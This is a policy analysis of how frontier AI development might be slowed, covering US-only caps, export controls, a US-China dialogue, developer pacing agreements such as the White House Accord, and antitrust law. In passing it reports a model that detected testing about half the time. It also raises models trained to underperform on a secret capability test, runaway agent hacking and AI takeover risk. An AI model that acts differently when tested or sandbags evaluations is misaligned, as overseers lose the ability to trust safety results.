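| Halt | It is gone after 12 months |

If American developers slow to half speed, their lead shrinks only until Chinese developers, with less to copy, slow to half speed too. On these assumptions, a US-only rule could halve the pace of American AI for years without China overtaking.

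The result depends heavily on how much Chinese developers copy, which nobody outside those companies knows. If copying accounted for only half of their progress, halving the American pace would shrink the lead towards zero, and an American halt would erase it in about eight months. The illustration also leaves out revenue. If customers moved to Chinese models, Chinese developers could buy more compute and would depend less on copying.

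Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones are similar to estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones, but the two comparisons are different. Epoch AI estimates that open models take about four months to match the best closed model on an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The AI Futures Project gives the same range for the gap between the two countries. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

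A lag on an index can understate or overstate the practical gap between models. Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, so an open model may match a closed one's score and still be worse at hacking or at a long programming job. But an open model that is four months behind may be good enough for a customer, and much cheaper. Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever American developers are using internally, so their real lead could be longer.

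The open-model lag matters more than the lead over China's best developers when a rule bans a lucrative capability, because the lag determines how soon customers have a substitute. The lead, measured against those developers' unreleased models as well, matters more when a rule is meant to slow dangerous research.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, thinks American developers must stay well ahead. He called them "our shield against SI" (super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI), according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He argued that the best defence against cyberattacks using foreign models is to let American companies keep working at the frontier.

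He has a point about cyberattacks. A defender with a better model can find and repair security flaws before an attacker's model finds them, and a shorter lead leaves less time for repairs.

But the lead protects the United States only if China can't steal the models behind it. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so China could obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company built one. Slowing capabilities development while improving security as fast as possible might therefore give the United States a larger lead later, when the models are more dangerous.

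Bessent's assessment of China also suggests there is some room to slow down. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. If he is right, the United States would be unlikely to lose its lead by showing a few months of restraint.

Supporters of a US-only slowdown make some optimistic assumptions too. The AI Futures Project expects the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The United States would need to notice this in time, which is difficult when the most important Chinese model may be unreleased. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI, so it presumably doesn't think they are good enough yet. The AI Futures Project also hopes China might follow an American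 slowdown because China wants AI development to be safe, but gives no evidence that it would.

Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer uses its head start to go slower without falling behind. The time gained can't exceed the lead, which may be small if everyone else is racing. He also lists ceding ground to authoritarian governments as one of the main ways restraint could do harm. But he warns against assuming that a rival country will race. If each country would hold back as long as the other did, announcing that the other will surely cheat could start the race both wanted to avoid.

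Under a cap, domestic developers could also lose customers to foreign rivals. The government could lift the cap in a day, but it couldn't order those customers to return. Anthropic depends heavily on its newest models, so a year without a better one could be very damaging if a foreign developer had one. That dependence also suggests that customers would return quickly for a better Claude, but Anthropic would still have lost a year of revenue and would have less compute later as a result.

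The objection that restraint would give China the lead is reasonable against a long American halt, but much weaker against a moderate slowdown that the government can reverse. How much of its lead the United States should give up depends on the danger. In the AI Futures Project's example, a risk ceiling nearly halves the danger of an AI takeover while the United States stays ahead, which makes giving up most of the lead an easy choice. Someone who put the risk of a takeover at 1% would probably keep the lead.

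### What export controls change

In the two-developer model, a developer that wins customers spends the extra revenue on compute. Export controls weaken that link for Chinese companies, because money is less useful to a developer that can't buy the best chips. The controls could therefore help a US-only rule hold for longer.

American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a good chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. If each used about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would draw 1.2 gigawatts, nearly two-thirds of the compute capacity OpenAI had in 2025. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted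 H200 shipments to China. Bessent instead attributed the low sales to Chinese companies, which he said had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips.

Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this, and a week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of helping supply restricted chips to China. Congress may go further in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader support adding chip restrictions to the bill.

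IFP wants tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, better tracking of chip sales, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. In the illustration above, Chinese developers would need 17 months instead of 12 to catch up after a halt if they could copy only half as fast. IFP wants to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated AI research, but export controls do not make American developers use the time that way. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep racing each other, a longer lead over China does not help either of them slow down.

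The controls can also make a later agreement harder, because they give China more reason to build its own chips, which American officials can't count from Nvidia's sales records. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI technology and supply chains, and a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings" the next day (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). On the other hand, a chip shortage might make China more willing to negotiate, since it could offer to limit how it uses chips in return for access to them.

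### What an international agreement would have to check

The AI Futures Project thinks US-only pacing could gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Its proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* describes such an agreement, in which the United States and China coordinate before either has serious regulation at home. The group now thinks starting with domestic rules and extending them later may be more realistic.

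The two governments would first have to agree on the limit. If both applied the same external-inference floor, the United States would keep its compute advantage, so China would have little reason to accept. Washington would surely reject an equal absolute cap, because it would remove that advantage. They might compromise, perhaps on a limit that allowed the United States a smaller lead than it has now.

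Inspectors would then need to know how many chips each country had. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, so a few companies' records could account for most of the chips. Nvidia has already said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Inspectors would have to count Chinese chips separately at the factories, which would require Beijing's cooperation.

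Counting chips isn't enough to determine how they are being used. The AI Futures Project suggests using network taps, devices that monitor the data passing between machines in a data centre. This can help identify training, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while many customer requests need only a small group. Plan A also proposes converting data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. Without such preparation, each country might have to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped training new models.

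Neither country would want foreign inspectors to learn its companies' methods or read their customers' data. To address the concern about methods, Plan A would make all AI research public, leaving fewer secrets to protect. The AI Futures Project finds this less attractive if only the United States did it, because the country would give away its algorithms and get nothing in return, though that matters less if China would steal them anyway.

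Undeclared chips may be the hardest problem. If an agreement allowed a country to use 5% of its declared compute for capability research, a hidden data centre with another 5% would double its research compute. If the limit were 50%, the same data centre would add only a tenth. So the more an agreement restricts research, the better inspectors must be at finding hidden compute.

Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material but missed a large secret weapons programme, which it uncovered only after the Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but signing it is voluntary. Large data centres are easier to spot than some nuclear laboratories because they use so much electricity, but a government could disguise one as an ordinary cloud facility or spread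 the chips among many buildings.

Even if every country complied, the risk from one leaving the agreement would grow, because companies would keep buying chips to serve customers and a country that left could switch them all to research. If the agreement had limited research to 5% of compute, leaving would let the country immediately multiply its research compute by up to 20. If its total compute had doubled every year for three years, it would also have eight times as much compute as when the agreement began. To deter this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Carlsmith mentions a similar idea, in which countries build their data centres to be vulnerable to attack in case cooperation breaks down. The threat might keep an agreement stable, but a false alarm could lead to an attack on data centres that hospitals and banks rely on.

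IFP's recommendations are more modest and would be useful even without a treaty. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology. The consortium would build test equipment, run prizes and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. Separately, intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor another country's compute without its help. IFP also wants policies that don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and verification would let a cautious country check whether its competitor was complying.

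### The US–China dialogue

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, he and President Trump agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would take place in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House gave the same deadline.

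It is unclear whether that round took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and a Caixin opinion article on 24 November still described it as planned for that month. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments also haven't explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked what that meant, he said they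 had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

None of this would limit what a developer may build. An incident channel could keep a runaway AI agent's hacking from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, which is valuable, but it would not change the competitive penalty. The channel is also still vague. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

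The same article quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. But Chan calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which supports Chan's view.

The dialogue could do more without a treaty. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggested that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both countries adopted similar requirements, an American developer would have less reason to fear that a Chinese competitor could skip them. IFP would go further and use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and prepare verification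 measures. Neither government has publicly said it will discuss verification.

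## What could the developers agree among themselves, and would they keep to it?

An agreement among developers could take effect much sooner than a law, since it needs neither 60 votes in the Senate nor the president's signature. It could also cover things that Congress would find hard to define, such as how much a company relies on its own coding model for research. But no developer has to join, and one that does might gain by breaking the agreement.

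### Pausing together after a failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes an early version of such an agreement. It begins with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or helping to develop a biological weapon. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, withholds it and similar models from customers, and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure, do the same with their similar models, and restrict access to those they already sell. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

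Under this scheme, a developer that finds a danger in its own model loses less than if it stopped alone, because its rivals stop too. It therefore has less reason to avoid looking for dangers. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would give developers more reason to avoid looking, because they would halt one company's model at a time.

Developers could also use the scheme to hurt each other. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a lagging one might trigger a pause to catch up. They leave open how bad a test result must be, and how similar two models must be, before both developers have to stop. A company could exploit either gap.

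They describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Only whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Contract among developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, because money or prestige can easily outweigh public pressure. A contract adds penalties, but courts rarely force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor offers the best mix of usefulness and realism for now, and that governments should eventually make pausing a legal duty.

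In the two-developer model, where A gives up coding and B keeps it, any of these versions would only delay the penalty, much as release approval would.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models, whether or not a particular model has failed a test. He would let training continue, but wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

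The first step is for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step regardless of what its competitors did.

In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Lawfare considers a coordinated pause the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns, so the developers would need the government's help, and Amodei wants an antitrust exemption. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), this includes a possible "speed limit" on AI systems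 that improve themselves, which Amodei compares to the Cold War treaties limiting nuclear missiles.

Infobae points out that the only step Anthropic takes alone is to let others watch it, which doesn't slow it down. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a later post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That did slow Anthropic down, but the company chose the length of the delay and can choose not to repeat it.

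### What the other executives said

OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said on a podcast in the summer that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported. He now agreed with Amodei and said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He made a firm promise that OpenAI would admit evaluators with employee-like access, but gave no figure for how much it would slow down.

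Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay, but then added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding capabilities back would protect a cautious developer's sales for a time, but it wouldn't stop a rival from using its own unreleased coding model to build the next one.

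Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among those early supporters, but at the end of September he praised the White House Accord, which includes audits but no slowdown, as "a significant positive step".

The executives could agree so quickly partly because "pacing" commits them to nothing specific. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote in November that "no one knows what that means" or how it would work in practice. He expects governments to attempt it anyway, and fears that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has designed a better one.

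### Six outsiders inside Anthropic

The plan has advanced furthest on embedded evaluators. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

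Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the original promise excellent but thinks neither company has delivered fully employee-like access.

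The companies also choose their own evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but that a co-founder of one of its funders, Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR's link to Anthropic is indirect and doesn't prove bias. The Accenture contract is a more serious problem because it gives Accenture a strong financial reason not to report that Anthropic had broken an agreement.

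For a pacing agreement, what evaluators may tell rivals matters as much as what they see. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic regards information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive, and a limit on training would depend on that information. An evaluator could keep it private by announcing only whether the company had stayed within the limit. If METR had teams inside several developers, it could do this for all of them and would come close to being the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett recommended.

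### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk of xAI, according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

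In the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promised four layers of control. The company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, both during training and in use. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator will check it independently. A committee of the board will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

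The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. KIOS notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told the station that reducing the risks would take liability, regulation and a change in the race.

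According to CNA, officials met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet. Six competitors have therefore accepted a common timetable, though only for setting up audits.

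None of the Accord's commitments limits compute, sets a pace or requires a company to hold back a capability that sells, so a developer that neglected coding would be as far behind with the Accord as without it. The auditors could still be useful later, because a company that already has an auditor in place can join a stricter agreement without months of preparation.

### Could an industry standards body do more?

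The signatories also promised to meet and "establish standards and best practices". In July, Hassabis had proposed a permanent body for this, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the AI version would start with voluntary reviews of models before release, which could later become a condition for selling them.

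FINRA can discipline brokers because American law makes nearly all of them join, and a broker it expels loses the right to deal with the public. A voluntary AI body could not threaten developers with a similar loss. If its reviews became a condition of sale, a developer could no longer gain customers in the United States by staying out, which would solve much of the problem with outsiders. But the body would still be reviewing safety, so B could sell its coding model once the safeguards were good enough.

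The Indian Express reports Amodei's view that companies should set standards together while legislation proceeds, and that embedded evaluators would make this easier. That seems right for practices like security and incident reporting, where a company loses little by adopting the common standard. It's much less clear that a body the developers fund would write a standard that would lose them their best customers.

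### What the agreement would have to say

Most of these plans rely on shared safety thresholds. Suppose every developer promises to withhold any model that could carry out a major cyberattack until it has safeguards. Every model that crosses the threshold is then delayed, so no developer gains by rushing to cross it. But below the threshold, B can still build the best coding model it can, and A, which neglected coding, still falls behind. Competition might even become fiercer just under the threshold, since that is where developers would make their money.

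Thresholds also depend on tests that are becoming unreliable. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An agreement would have to settle in advance whether developers must stop or may continue after an inconclusive result, because a threshold that lets them continue will rarely constrain them.

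To remove the penalty, the developers would have to name the lucrative capability or equalise what they can spend on it. They could agree, for example, not to sell or internally use a model above a certain level of coding skill before a certain date. Evaluators would measure the skill with a secret test. The limit would equalise A and B directly, but a developer might train its model to do badly on anything that looked like the test and well otherwise.

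They could instead limit the inputs. A rule of one large training run a year would let B make its run larger than A's, so the agreement would also need an absolute cap on the compute in each run. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that Amodei concedes such limits may be "gameable".

A limit on AI-led research would affect the coding race more directly, because B could no longer turn its better coding model into faster research. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, whereas satellites could count missiles. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering users' questions. This objection is strong against a treaty between hostile states but weaker against an agreement among companies that all have evaluators inside, since an evaluator can read the research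 logs. Somebody would still have to decide when an engineer who approves hundreds of AI-written experiments a day is still leading the work.

None of these limits on inputs would stop B from earning more than A. B could equalise revenue as well by paying A a tenth of its income, which would leave each with 90% of what B earned before. Cartels share profits this way, but B would have little reason to sign such an agreement.

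### When does cheating pay?

Two developers that cared only about money would have no reason to agree to stop selling AI for coding. In the two-developer model, each would earn 20% less than if both kept selling it, so both would gain financially if the agreement collapsed. To have a reason to agree, a developer must value the lower danger, or the savings from a slower race, more than the revenue it gives up.

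Let b be that net benefit each month, compared with racing, and let g be the extra monthly gain from cheating while the others comply. The cheat keeps both until its rivals have noticed and caught up, which takes T months, and after that everyone races for good. If developers discount the future by a rate r each month, compliance pays when

b / g ≥ exp(rT) − 1

The rate r includes the chance that the agreement would have ended anyway, so it may be quite high. The table shows how large the benefit of the agreement must be as a share of the gain from cheating. The values are illustrative.

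| Months until rivals have caught up | r = 2% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 16% |
| 10 | 22% | 65% |
| 18 | 43% | 146% |

Even a modest fear of the danger is enough to keep a developer to the agreement if rivals can respond to cheating within three months. If they need a year and a half and the agreement looks shaky, the developer will comply only if it values the agreement more than cheating.

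If B cheats only by using a forbidden coding model for its own research, its rivals may not notice until B's next product is surprisingly good. Evaluators and whistleblowers shorten that delay, although six people can't watch everything in a company with thousands of employees.

Evaluators can't shorten the time that rivals need to catch up with a developer that cheats. A rival could prepare by training a strong coding model and keeping it unused, but it would then have done much of the work that the agreement was meant to prevent, and it would be strongly tempted to use the model.

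The threat to resume racing is also weak because a developer that sincerely thinks the race could kill everyone may not want to restart it when one rival cheats. So the developers with the strongest reason to comply make the least convincing threats. Contractual fines avoid this problem, because the other members gain by collecting them. But if cheating added 25% to a developer's revenue and an auditor had an even chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed half the revenue the developer would have made honestly over the same period to deter it. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that cloud companies write pauses into their terms of service and cut off developers that ignore them. This could work against Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, but not against Google, which owns its own.

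Reputation already provides some enforcement. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Recruits can reward a published evaluator agreement in this way, but not restraint in a secret research programme, because they can't see it.

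### Developers that stay outside

The Accord's signatories include the five leading American frontier developers, so an agreement among them would cover most American frontier development. It would not cover Amazon or Microsoft, which also train their own models, or any developer in China.

An outsider makes the agreement less valuable to its members. Suppose membership costs each developer 20 units of revenue a month and reduces the danger by an amount that each values at 30, so b is 10. If one outsider undoes a third of that reduction, the benefit falls to 20 and b to zero, even before the outsider wins any customers. Every member would then do better by cheating, however quickly the others responded.

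The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which both players may prefer to pause but each fears that the other will exploit a pause. In another outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The more the players expect to gain by winning, the fewer the situations in which any agreement is rational. Companies that tell investors they are building the most valuable technology in history are therefore unlikely to hold back, unless they fear it as much as some of their executives claim to.

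Amodei accepts that an agreement among developers would not bind companies that refuse to join. In his September essay, as quoted in The American Conservative, he calls regulation the most effective way to pace AI development because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". His November essay outlines legislation that includes embedded evaluators and speed limits.

### How companies have kept earlier promises

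In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models internally and externally, share information about risks and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. By the following summer they had made progress on testing and cybersecurity but less on publicly reporting what their systems could do, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only some said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop also cautions that the companies might have done the same work without the pledge.

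Promises that could make a developer fall behind its competitors have fared worse. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Later, within two years of the summit, Anthropic made its own pledge to pause depend on its lead over competitors.

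Such a clause resembles the threat that could keep developers to an agreement, since rivals can see that carelessness won't win them a lasting advantage. But any competitor can trigger it, including one that never promised anything. If several developers have clauses like this, a single careless company can release them all from their promises.

In 1998 the European carmakers' association made a more specific promise than anything the AI developers have signed. It agreed with the European Commission to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 185 grams per kilometre to 140 by 2008. The Commission could measure the result every year and had threatened to legislate if the industry failed. Emissions fell, but only to about 154 grams. Buyers wanted heavier and more powerful cars, and a manufacturer that refused to build them would have lost sales to the others. The agreement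 set a target for the whole industry and did not penalise a company that did less than its share.

In 2009 the EU replaced the agreement with a law that gave each manufacturer its own target and fined it for every gram over it. By 2015 the official average was about 120 grams, below the legal target of 130. Part of that improvement appeared only in the official laboratory test, because carmakers had become better at doing well on it, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road had grown.

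## Does competition law permit such an agreement?

The European carmakers made their emissions promise to a regulator. If AI developers promised one another to hold back a capability, no regulator would be backing the agreement, and they could face lawsuits under American competition law for keeping it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The ban also requires an agreement, so a developer that decides alone to neglect coding does not violate it, even if its rivals later do the same for their own reasons.

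Courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. They treat some as illegal in themselves (per se), whatever the companies' reasons. These are mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Defendants usually win under this second test, so much of the legal argument is about which test applies.

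The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring civil ones. Customers can also sue, normally for three times their losses, and each member of an illegal agreement is liable for the whole amount. If a court found that a pact had made Anthropic's products worth 5% less than customers paid in the third quarter of 2026, the damages on revenue of $16.8 billion would be about $2.5 billion.

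### Why slowing down can count as restricting output

In the most detailed legal analysis, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks a court could treat a joint pause, a coordinated delay of releases or an agreed limit on capabilities as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight, a law firm, also warns that an agreement can restrict output by limiting the quality or pace of production as well as the quantity. For example, if an agreement delays a better coding model from March to December, customers lose nine months of its use, even if they can buy as many tokens as they like.

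Courts sometimes hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without a full hearing. They are also more lenient when a product couldn't exist without cooperation, as with sports leagues, whose teams must agree on rules. AI developers could argue that their agreement is unfamiliar, but could hardly argue that their products depend on it, since they already sell models without one.

A safety motive would be of limited help to the developers. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a defendant could not argue that competition itself was harmful.

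Developers might therefore be unable to count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit even under the rule of reason. They would have to argue that the agreement improved what customers buy. That argument is plausible for an agreement that makes models more secure, but much harder to make for one that withholds a product customers want.

Felstead applies the law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett described. Truly voluntary pauses raise little concern because nobody has agreed to anything, and a legally required pause is not a violation. A contract among developers to pause runs a considerable risk of being illegal per se. With a shared auditor, developers would have a respectable argument that the rule of reason applies if the auditor was independent and the tests left little to discretion.

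### Threat warnings, safety tests and a promise about coding

Suppose OpenAI discovers a trick that makes models write malware and warns Anthropic and Google about it. The warning helps them defend their models and doesn't limit what anyone sells. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Warnings about AI models could be treated the same way, provided that developers left out prices and release dates. Leaving out commercial information is harder when the flaw is in an unreleased model, because describing the flaw may reveal what the company plans to sell.

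Sharing a safety test also carries fairly little legal risk if each developer decides for itself what to do with the results. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to this in 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's public models. The risk grows if developers promise to withhold every model that fails, because a failed test then keeps a product off the market by agreement. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason if the test was objective and competitors didn't control it.

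Companies have used safety standards against competitors before. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the vote was not exempt from antitrust law. Large AI developers could similarly write a test that only they could afford to pass.

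A promise not to prioritise coding would be much harder to defend in court. The developers would be agreeing to offer worse coding models, or offer them later, to customers who were ready to pay, without pooling research or creating anything together. Leaving coding to Anthropic and consumer chatbots to OpenAI would be no safer, because dividing a market by product is another classic per se violation. Softening the promise to one of investing less in coding would not help much either, because the developers would still be making an agreement with their competitors.

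Yet this promise is the most direct remedy for the competitive penalty, because it stops developer B from taking the coding customers that A gives up. The Sherman Act protects that rivalry for customers. The table combines the likely legal treatment with the two-developer model, in which coding brings in 20% of revenue.

| Agreement | Likely treatment in a US court | A's compute relative to B's |
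|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Lawful if it leaves out prices and product plans | 0.64 |
| Common safety test | Rule of reason; riskier if failing models must stay off the market | 0.64 once B's model passes |
| Promise to hold back coding | Serious risk of being illegal per se | 1 |

### What existing law and guidance can protect

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to companies that carry out a joint research venture under a contract. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, anyone who sues them can recover only actual losses, not three times as much. The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it would probably protect developers that designed a safety test together. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a member's product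 or divide a market, so it would not protect a promise about coding.

Felstead suggests amending the act to allow time-limited, reviewable pauses in response to a specific danger. This would help after a model failed a test, but would be less useful to developers that wanted to hold coding back as a precaution, before any particular model had proved dangerous.

Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to say. Felstead thinks the risk of the third answer may explain why developers haven't asked, because it would leave them more uncertain and the government would know their plans. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and it doesn't stop a customer or a state from suing.

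New guidance could cover the whole industry at once. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. These included "safety zones" for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and for joint research that faced at least three independent competitors. Felstead doubts that such limits would help frontier developers. A pact that included all the leading ones would presumably fail both tests, and one that left some out would not remove the penalty. He wants new guidelines that either create a safe harbour for AI safety work or commit the agencies to judging it under the rule of reason.

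According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, such guidance would bind only the agencies, though courts might find it persuasive. The commentary also warns that the 2014 statement on cyber threats doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing. Guidance can reassure developers about cooperation that was probably already legal, but an agency can't make a per se violation legal by publishing a policy.

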